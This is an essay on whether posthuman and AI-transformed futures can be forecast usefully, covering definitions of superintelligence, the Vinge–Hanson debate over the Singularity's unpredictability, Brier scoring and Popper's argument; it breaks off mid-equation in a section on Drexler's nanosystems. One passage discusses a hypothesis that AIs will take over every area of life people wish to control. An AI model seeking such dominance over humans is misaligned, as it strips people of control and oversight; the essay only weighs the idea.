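# Can posthuman futures and AI-driven transformation be forecast in useful detail?

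## What does it mean to forecast a transformed future in useful detail?

Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers have described a coming period in which technology changes human life at least as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Most expect the change to come from minds that surpass human ones, either machines or people altered by technology. Some give a year for it and describe the world that follows. Others think such predictions have no basis, or that forecasters can identify only broad trends and a few hard limits. These positions are difficult to compare because their holders use the same words for different things and rarely say how to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

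### Posthumans, superintelligence and transformative AI

A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose abilities greatly exceed those of any present human. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a statement of the common ground among advocates of human enhancement, requires a gap so wide that the being would no longer be clearly human by present standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader definition in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (2013), which requires only one posthuman capacity and considers healthspan, cognition and emotion as candidates. Someone with an ordinary mind who stayed healthy for five hundred years would therefore count. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he also describes a posthuman condition, which is a civilisation's level of technological or economic development when it radically changes human life. A civilisation could reach this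 condition without directly altering human nature, so a forecast of the condition is not necessarily a forecast of posthuman beings.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He leaves open whether it runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. David Chalmers, also a philosopher, uses a stricter definition in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses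 the term AI+ for a system that merely outdoes the most intelligent human. Two people using these different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same machine meant that a forecast of superintelligence had come true.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the definition refers only to effects, many narrow systems could together satisfy it even if none were more intelligent overall than a person, while a superintelligence that its owners kept switched off would not. For a sense of the scale, Bostrom puts the human population at about 5 million ten thousand years ago, when people were hunter-gatherers, and at about 200 million by the year 1.

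### Three claims inside the word "Singularity"

The Singularity is a proposed period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, abruptly changes the human condition. The word goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress with his colleague John von Neumann. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it in a 1983 opinion article and spread it further with a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including exponential growth and, almost the opposite, the point at which growth begins to slow.

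In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to Vinge, Bostrom separates three claims. Verticality is the claim that change becomes extremely fast, Superintelligence is the claim that minds far beyond ours come into existence, and Unpredictability is the claim that nobody living beforehand can know what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asks whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, Vinge would say that there had been no Singularity or that he had been mistaken about its nature. Bostrom calls this a purely verbal question, but one to settle before people talk past each other.

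Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If engineers learn to build almost anything atom by atom but nobody builds a superintelligence, Bostrom expects progress to be very fast by today's standards, though human designers would still need several years before most goods came from the new process. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky of the opposite case, in which machines overtake humans without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant at *X* and machine intelligence grows in a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*, so the machines pass the humans at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b* and keep improving at the same rate. The crossing will still look like a sudden jump if people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

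Unlike the other two, unpredictability concerns the forecaster's knowledge. Vinge argues, roughly, that one would have to be as intelligent as the new minds to know what they will do. Bostrom regards unpredictability as a very strong claim because it means that this knowledge is impossible to get, not just that we lack it now. If that were right, nobody could choose an action today for its effects on the later world.

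In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted the debate into three schools along similar lines and argued that their mild versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both those who say that the period is unknowable and those who expect an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI and each round makes the next faster, so the old curve would no longer apply. People who say "the Singularity is coming" may therefore be relying on a confident extrapolation or denying that extrapolation works.

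The word "singularity" also suggests a quantity that goes to infinity, and one argument reaches that conclusion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule this out. He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion whether or not speed becomes infinite, and thinks the argument still gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to rise far past the human level.

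Forecasts must also distinguish how fast a transition happens from when it happens. Bostrom observes that people who expect an abrupt transition usually expect it within a few decades, though neither belief implies the other, and an abrupt transition could be three centuries away.

### What a forecast can state

People tend to think of a prediction as an event with a date attached. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, use a broader definition, on which a prediction is anything that constrains what one expects of the future. They sort predictions about AI into four types:

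- Timelines and outcome predictions say when a milestone will arrive. An example is the claim that an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2000.
- Scenarios say what will follow if certain conditions hold. One example is the claim that AI of human ability, once it can be copied easily and run at little cost, would put ordinary people out of work on a large scale.
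- Plans say that a particular course of action would reach a goal, for instance that engineers who scanned someone's brain and ran the result as a computer simulation would end up with a working AI.
- Issues and metastatements concern obstacles, impossibilities or features of AI in general. The physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI requires a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology is one of them.

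Timelines get most of the attention, yet only 95 of the 257 AI predictions in the database that Armstrong and Sotala used counted as timelines.

It also helps to sort forecasts of a transformed future by their content. A date is the easiest content to check and often the hardest to support. Bostrom gives one reason, which is that a study of what physics permits shows at best what people will be able to build if they want to, not when they will be able to build it. A direction of change needs less support, because one can predict that technical knowledge will keep accumulating, or that computing will get cheaper, without naming a year for any particular result.

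Forecasts based on limits are firmer still. Armstrong and Sotala give the example that anyone who accepts the conservation of energy can rule out perpetual motion machines in every possible future. Sandberg gives an example with larger consequences. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume of space that a civilisation can reach in time *t* grows at most as 4π*c*³*t*³/3, where *c* is the speed of light. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any cube, so growth that depends on material resources must eventually slow down, even with space travel. But this limit barely constrains forecasts for the next several centuries. Other limits rule out less than they seem to. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof doesn't rule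 out AI, because an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet.

A conditional forecast is a claim about what follows if a stated condition holds, so the term covers both the scenarios and the plans in the list above. A writer can make a conditional forecast about wages after brain emulation arrives without knowing when it will arrive. If the condition never comes about, the forecast can't be checked, because it is neither right nor wrong.

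The most ambitious forecasts describe daily life in a later society, such as what its inhabitants do for a living, how they raise or copy their young, and who governs them. Readers usually want this detail most, and it combines many separate claims, each of which can be wrong.

How far away the future is does not determine which of these things we can predict. In Bostrom's example, nobody may know where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, though everybody knows where she will be after five. He thinks the very distant future, which is a matter for cosmology, may be easier to predict than the next century.

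### How to score a forecast

A forecast must rule out some outcomes before anyone can score it. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is nearly specific enough, and lacks only the rules of the test. Another author's prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040 needs more explanation. Armstrong and colleagues remark that one must read that author's paper carefully to find out what would count as an Omega point.

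The second requirement is a probability. "AI may transform the economy by 2040" survives any outcome. "There is an 80% chance that it will" can earn a mark, and the usual one is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

(*p* − outcome)²

and lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 the mark of a person who knows nothing and admits it. The penalty for confident error is heavy. If a forecaster says 80% again and again, more than 65% of those events must happen before her average gets below 0.25.

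The formula also gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds up to 100% to sound impressive, her expected score worsens to 0.30.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the events to which she gives an 80% probability happen, as do about 30% of those to which she gives 30%. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecaster can still be no help to anybody. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Her neighbour looks at the sky and says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the rest.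 If he is also well calibrated, his average is 0.11, because his forecasts distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not.

The 30% in that town is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened, and it serves as a starting estimate before considering the particular case. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar method, the outside view, in which the forecaster groups a new case with earlier ones and expects it to follow their pattern. They cite evidence that this improves accuracy in at least some domains, but they criticize forecasters for rarely justifying the grouping. For transformative AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice. If the relevant class is "revolutions on the scale of farming and industry", there have been two in about ten thousand years, which suggests a 2% chance in any given century. If the class is "things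 that follow the exponential curves of computing", the same method suggests an early arrival. Neither class is absurd, and two revolutions would be a small sample even if everyone agreed to use the first class.

Scoring these forecasts is also hard because calibration shows up only over many forecasts, and a transformation of the whole world may happen once. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. That is a proper forecast with a deadline, but it can't be scored until such an AI arrives or the century ends. Even then, a single result would be little evidence about his judgement, since someone who gives an event a 40% chance isn't shown to be wrong when it happens. The remaining option is to test the same person or method on similar questions that resolve sooner, and to ask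 how far the skill is likely to carry over.

### The test of usefulness

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing in 2001 about the social effects of nanotechnology, argued that preparing for the future requires a capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that each of these involves prediction. Learning from experience helps only if the lessons will still apply, and calling an institution resilient is a prediction about how it will behave under strain. His reply seems right to me, but it shows only that some prediction is unavoidable. A planner could accept it and still distrust more specific forecasts.

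A forecast is useful here if it beats a simple baseline and could change a decision. The baseline may be a coin toss, a base rate, or the assumption that present trends continue. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would avert a $50 loss. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A forecaster who moves the estimate from 1% to 5% has therefore changed the right decision, while one who moves it from 30% to 60% has not, however good the work behind it. A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful, because the score barely differs between estimates of 1% and 5%. If the loss never occurs, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025.

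A forecast can be useful with little detail. Bostrom argues that predictability is a matter of degree, so we have some of it if we can rule out one scenario or give a reason to think one likelier than another. He calculates that someone who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. A pension fund could use a well-founded 10% chance that a treatment with this effect will exist by 2060, even if the forecast didn't specify who would invent it or how.

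Adding detail makes a forecast more informative but less likely to be true, because each added claim could be wrong. But a forecast can also be too vague. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. Armstrong and colleagues draw a weaker prediction from his argument, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs, which is easier to believe but rules out far less. The right amount of detail depends on the decision the forecast is for. The pension fund needs to know how long its members will live and whether they will still be earning at ninety, but not what their houses will be like.

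## Would minds smarter than ours make the future unknowable?

If nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence arrives, most forecasts of that world are worthless, however carefully reasoned. Vinge, then a mathematician at San Diego State University, argued for this conclusion at a NASA symposium in 1993. Five years later, a group of his readers examined the argument in detail, and he retreated to a weaker version.

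### Vinge's argument

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expects people to create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and he lists four ways they might do it. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes makes him more confident, since only one has to work.

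Natural selection solves problems by trying solutions out in the world, which takes many generations. Humans can imagine what would happen and drop a bad idea without acting on it, which Vinge says lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. They could also design still more intelligent minds, starting an intelligence explosion.

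He concludes that our old models of the world will fail at that point. Science fiction writers noticed this first because they try to write specific stories about what technology will do. They came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires in a time after humans, and now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong there.

Faster thinking alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge uses the term weak superhumanity for a human mind that simply runs faster, and he doubts that this is the important case. A dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without one human insight. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. Such minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem. Vinge thinks our ideas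 of good and evil would no longer apply, because they presuppose separate, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

Vinge's 1993 essay compares us with animals in general, and his goldfish comparison came later. The philosopher Max More quotes Vinge's account of it in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge imagines bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997 and thinks one could explain to him within a day or two how everything works. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". According to Vinge, earlier technical change was like Twain's case, and the Singularity will be like the goldfish's.

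Vinge's conclusion that we can't know what new minds will do depends on the premise that a mind cannot understand one far more intelligent than itself. It doesn't follow merely from the claims that these minds will be more intelligent than ours and will change the world quickly. His main reason to believe the extra premise is the goldfish comparison.

But the story is about following an explanation, which is different from predicting. Even if Twain, who died in 1910, could have understood 1997 after two days of lessons, he could not have described it in advance. So if we are like Twain, we will be able to understand an explanation of the posthuman world, but we might still be unable to forecast it.

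### Are we the goldfish?

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how he invited 34 people to comment on the concept in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in using technology to surpass human limits. Vinge observed that the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas his critics usually doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

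In his own comment, Hanson denies that minds are ranked so that each is opaque to those below it. He draws on the distinction in the theory of language and computation between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. A goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of abstract thought about anything, whereas humans can think abstractly and already have several sciences of mind. He says even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything that a person explains in enough detail. The best account of the new minds may require concepts that nobody has yet, but he sees little reason to think we couldn't develop them or learn them from someone else. He adds that a group of people can understand things that no member of it understands, so humanity can understand more than a single brain can. He expects our vision of the future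 to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at the wall.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, makes a version of the same argument in terms of computers. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and many people seem able to act as one. Sullivan therefore compares the gap between us and a posthuman to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he has seen no evidence of anything above us in that way.

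This is a good reply to the goldfish argument, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Suppose a person could follow a posthuman's reasoning but needed a thousand times as long. She would need nearly three years to work through one day of its thought, and by then it would have had another thousand days to think. So even if she can understand its thinking in principle, she may not be able to predict it in time.

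Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had begun to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what goes on in our own minds is already unconscious, and a superhuman might be much like a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition produced by an enormous amount of unconscious work. We could then understand what it had decided without being able to follow how it got there.

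Understanding may also matter less than both men assume. Hal Finney, a member of the list, pointed out that insects predict humans fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly's instinct to flee large animals is a correct though very crude model of humans, who do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and roaches even manage to live off us. Finney expects that we could likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their mental lives. But insects owe their instincts to a very long history among larger animals, and we have no history with posthumans. Instincts can also fail when conditions change, as those of moths did when people put lamps outdoors.

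### What it takes to predict something

The physicist Michael Nielsen finds three hypotheses in Vinge's view. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that within decades AIs will take over every area of life where people care about being in charge. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that we can make no predictions beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that trying to predict is pointless because new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow.

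He considers the first highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want power over everyone else, and he notes that Richard Feynman never ran for president. They also may not compete with us for the same things, just as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth. Human life would be about as predictable as it is now in any areas the machines left alone. If he is right, superintelligence might make only part of the future unknowable.

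Nielsen argues against the second hypothesis. Much like Bostrom, he says that we can predict something when we have grounds for giving different probabilities to different outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this definition, anyone who says the posthuman world is wholly unpredictable must treat all its possible states as equally likely. That is hard to do consistently, because the probabilities depend on how one lists the states. Survival has a probability of 1/2 if the list is "humans survive" and "humans die out", but 2/3 if one divides survival into "humans govern themselves" and "machines govern them". Someone who claims to know nothing about the posthuman world has no basis for choosing one list over the other.

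In response to the third hypothesis, Nielsen says we know rather little about what the laws of physics allow, but can find out more. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that neither a classical nor a quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Even for modest cases, a dominant AI would run out of space and time. Vinge had once suggested, perhaps through a fictional character, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. He later agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach.

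These examples refute the claim that we can know nothing about a posthuman world, but we learn little from them. Nielsen says that such constraints are arguably not so interesting. He is also unsure whether we can say much about how social, political and economic institutions will evolve, which forecasters find hard to predict even in their own society.

Bostrom objects that people who accept unpredictability lose any reason to steer the outcome, and this objection applies to Vinge's own essay. Vinge writes there that we have the freedom to set the initial conditions so that events unfold in less harmful ways, although he adds that the right nudge may be far from clear. He also says that human extinction is possible, that the later world will have extremely fast networks between minds, and that automation of about human ability would still have uses. Nobody who believed literally in the wall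 could consistently say any of this. An unwelcome consequence doesn't make a claim false, but Vinge, the claim's best-known advocate, did not accept the consequence either. Bostrom thinks that some behaviour of the new minds is predictable, such as their expansion into space.

Sandberg complained that many conversations end with someone announcing that we cannot predict anything about the world after the Singularity, much as a believer might end one by calling something the will of God. Hanson had seen Vinge's admirers rebuke people for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation and that, if the transition is slow, it is "a matter of life and death" that people engage in it. Sandberg's complaint isn't evidence about whether the wall exists, but it suggests why the belief could last even if it were false, since people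 who hold it don't make the forecasts that would test it.

### A wall or a horizon

Things further off are always harder to predict, so a wall has to involve something more than distance. Hanson (1998) explains the difference in *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the list from July of that year. When someone at time *A* makes a prediction about a later time *B*, the difficulty grows with *B* − *A*, whatever the two dates are. Believers in a wall add that there is a special date *S*, and that a prediction is harder still if *A* < *S* < *B*. If *S* were 2030, a forecast made in 2000 about 2040 would be harder than one made in 1960 about 2000, although both look forty years ahead. Hanson had asked his correspondent for an argument for this extra difficulty and complained of hearing only that prediction is hard. When the correspondent answered that a posthuman whose actions he could predict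 would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson pointed to the "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

Alexander Chislenko, who was modelling an economy of independent software agents, doubts that there is any single date *S*. He writes that every prediction has an observer, so he prefers to speak of a "Concept Horizon", which people reach at different points and which moves as they do. Most people have already reached it, because they have no relevant model of how modern civilisation develops. Large research organisations may eventually see further than individuals. Chislenko's horizon is close to what other writers call the prediction horizon, the point beyond which we can currently say nothing useful about the future.

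*Re: Black Goo*, a 1997 mailing-list message, argues that if the Singularity is by definition the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it will not occur for anyone who finds a way to predict something beyond it, even if technology explodes all around them. The writer would keep "singularity" for the explosion and call the limit of prediction "the horizon".

Vinge partly agreed: he accepted that a person who became superhuman would experience the change more as a horizon, but he doubted that they would still be the same person. A child in some sense includes the embryo it came from, yet nobody would describe its growth as the embryo seeing a little further. This point about identity is reasonable, but it does not support a fixed date beyond which outside observers can see nothing.

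If the wall is fixed, the stretch of future that forecasters can see should shrink every year, whereas a moving horizon might stay at the same distance. Vinge's evidence that this stretch is shrinking is weak. He cites the experience of science fiction writers and recalls that in the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that would take decades to enter the general culture, but that by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He concedes that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

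The computer scientist Nick Szabo later made a blunter objection. He wrote that if a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather. Few people in the early 1950s imagined life after the sexual revolution, and few in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read. He asked what is new about an unpredictable future, given that futurists have always been bad at predicting.

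A commenter on his blog replied that we can predict a lot about markets and weather. Nobody knows what share prices will be next Tuesday, but analysts can estimate the average return over decades and know that violent swings are more common than a bell curve would suggest. That is a fair point, and it makes the stock market a good example of Hanson's fog, where we can see the general shape but not the details. Szabo's objection still works against anyone who defines the Singularity by unpredictability alone, but not against someone who claims only that prediction will be harder than before, or hard in a different way. In the passage that More quotes, Vinge says that the change will be unknowable "in a different way" from earlier technical change, and he again means the difference between Twain and the goldfish.

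### The claim that survives

In his reply to the thirteen, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He held that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible.

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) found little to object to in the new wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants will become if they go on improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge's view is radical because he expects a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson wanted the debate to focus on that claim about timing. Max More had challenged it too, and Hanson thought Vinge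 had answered both of them only by repeating his analogy with evolution.

The speed of the transition also affects how much we can know. If it took a century, people could study each new kind of mind as it appeared and revise their forecasts, so each forecast would have to cover only a short period. If it took a week, a forecast made beforehand would have to cover the whole transition.

Vinge did not defend his timing. In a message of 16 September, he wrote that his concept left the form of the posthuman world entirely open. He thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt takeoff from computing spread finely over many small devices. The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. This ranking is a prediction by Nielsen's definition, but it covers only how the change begins, not the world afterwards. Hanson gave up,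 writing in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Hanson, 1998) that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

That verdict is slightly too harsh, because the mild claim can be made precise. It says that, for the same kind of question and the same number of years ahead, forecasters will do worse if superhuman minds arrive between the forecast and the outcome. This is plausible for any forecast that relies on facts about human beings, such as that they very rarely live past 110, have one body each and need about two decades to grow up. Demographers could count on these facts throughout the twentieth century, but might not be able to in a posthuman one. There is no reason to expect extra difficulty for a forecast that relies on the speed of light or on a theorem about computation. So superhuman minds would make only some parts of the future much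 harder to foresee, and a forecaster has to check which regularities each forecast relies on.

### Facts about a posthuman world and the experience of living in it

The claim that smarter minds would make the future unknowable is convincing partly because we cannot imagine being posthuman. Bostrom treats this as a separate problem from predicting what posthumans would do. Suppose we knew that the most powerful minds of the future would arrange all the matter they could reach to produce as much pleasure as possible. We would know something very important about that world, but we might still be unable to work out which physical structures produce the most pleasure. Even if we could, we would not know how the pleasure felt. Bostrom says posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this last sense as we are to goldfish, but he thinks ordinary humans could still usefully predict many aspects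 of how they behave and think.

People can often predict how something will go without knowing how it feels. A midwife who has never had children can often tell how a labour will go. Most of what Vinge finds strange about strong superhumanity, such as selves that merge and divide, is strange because we don't know what it would be like, but we can still reason about its effects. For example, if voters could copy themselves overnight, an election with one vote per person would go to whoever made the most copies.

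A government writing the election law needs only the fact, but someone deciding whether to become posthuman also needs to know what the experience would be like, and there Vinge's pessimism is harder to answer. Vinge argues that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. It would have to grow, and he asks what fellow-feeling the much larger mind could have for the one it grew from. The person deciding might have an excellent forecast of the later mind's lifespan and abilities and still not know whether she would want to be it.

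## Can an invention be predicted before it is made?

An older argument against forecasting applies even if machines never surpass us. The future depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and nobody can describe a discovery in advance without making it. If this argument works, people in 1900 could not have forecast the twentieth century, and we are no better able to forecast the rest of the twenty-first.

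### The argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant any theory, such as Marx's, that claims to predict the course of human history from its laws or rhythms. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through Popper's five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
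2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism, which needs such a theory, collapses.

Popper's reason for the second step is that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing in itself, but he also claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor can work out its own future results. A teacher can often predict what her student will discover next week because she already knows it, but nobody already knows what humanity as a whole will discover.

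McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon make mass starvation inevitable. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx's predictions had a further problem, because his own books added to human knowledge. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent the revolution he expected.

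Alasdair MacIntyre, also a philosopher, gives a simpler example in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His companion asks what a wheel is. He describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

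In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch makes a related distinction between prediction, which draws a conclusion from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer who dates the next eclipse is predicting, because nothing people learn before then is likely to change the Moon's orbit. But Deutsch says, in a passage quoted on the website noah's notes, that if new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can give even its probability. People in 1900, for example, did not consider the internet unlikely, because they had never thought of it. Deutsch's claim goes further than Popper's steps, because it rules out cautious forecasts with percentages as well as confident ones.

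### What the argument leaves open

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then of course we don't know it. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know an answer they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, logic alone can't show that our descendants will know anything important that we don't. The article accepts that past discoveries make it very likely that they will. But expecting this is itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge, so anyone who expects it has already accepted that some such forecasts are possible.

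The third step is too broad, because new knowledge may strongly influence history without affecting every part of it. For example, the number of 60-year-olds in the world in 2046 cannot exceed the number of 40-year-olds in 2026, whatever doctors discover. Popper conceded that his argument doesn't refute every social prediction, and he exempted conditional forecasts, such as those from some economic theories. Malthus could have made a defensible conditional forecast by saying that people would starve unless farmers learned to grow much more food.

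MacIntyre's example shows that nobody can describe a new concept before someone has it, but a forecaster can often describe the problem it would solve. The man in the Stone Age could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads without telling his companion anything about wheels. The Mises Wire article mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. Such forecasts are vague, since the easier way to move loads might have been a sledge or a tame ox. They also miss discoveries that answer no question anyone has asked, such as X-rays, which nobody was looking for when Wilhelm Röntgen found them in 1895.

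A forecaster can also estimate roughly when a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Suppose mathematicians keep a list of 100 open problems and in a typical year solve about 5% of them. A forecaster who knows none of the solutions can expect about five next year. If each problem has an independent 5% chance of being solved, the chance that none is solved is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Deutsch could reply that nobody has explained why the rate should continue, and a new method might solve thirty problems at once. That is a good reason to be less confident, but hardly a reason to ignore the record. The record is much less informative about when a particular problem will be solved. The average wait would be twenty years, and there would still be a 13% chance that the problem was open after forty.

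Performance can be forecast separately, by extrapolating from past improvements or by using physical limits, as Nielsen did. Physical limits show what no future device will exceed, while a design helps show that future devices could do at least a certain amount. Working from a design also avoids MacIntyre's difficulty, because after someone has described a wheel, it still has to be built.

### Exploratory engineering

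The engineer Eric Drexler finds such lower bounds using a method he calls exploratory engineering. He designs a device that nobody can yet build and uses well-established physics to calculate what it would do. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that the work resembles the first phase of ordinary engineering design, but its purpose is to assess what a later technology could do rather than to develop a product. In a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", which he contrasts with the consequences of human actions.

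Drexler's model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a study of space rockets in 1903, when nobody could build a large one. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed that a rocket gains is

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass at launch and *m*₁ the mass after the fuel has burned. Low orbit requires about 8 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 4, the ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ must be *e*², or 7.4, so fuel must make up about 86% of the launch mass. That is difficult but clearly not impossible. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, and nothing in the equation could have told him how long it would take.

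Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* applies this method to mechanosynthesis, in which machines build objects by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen points. One of its designs is a stiff robotic arm of about 4 million atoms. Drexler assumes that the arm works in a vacuum and is made of something as stiff as diamond. To keep the analysis manageable, he models the parts as solid blocks with a given stiffness and does not specify every atom.

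The arm works quickly because it is small. A part that is a million times smaller but moves at the same speed crosses its own length in a millionth of the time. If a metre-long factory arm makes one movement per second, an arm a millionth as long makes a million. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) quotes the book's claims of more than a million operations per second for each device and a kilogram of products in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. If each operation added one atom, an arm would take about four seconds to add as many atoms as it contains.

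Heat makes any such arm shake, so the designer has to check that it will stay on target. If the arm has sideways stiffness *s*, the probability that it is off by more than a distance *d* at a given moment is

*P* = exp(−*sd*²/2*k*ₛ*T*)

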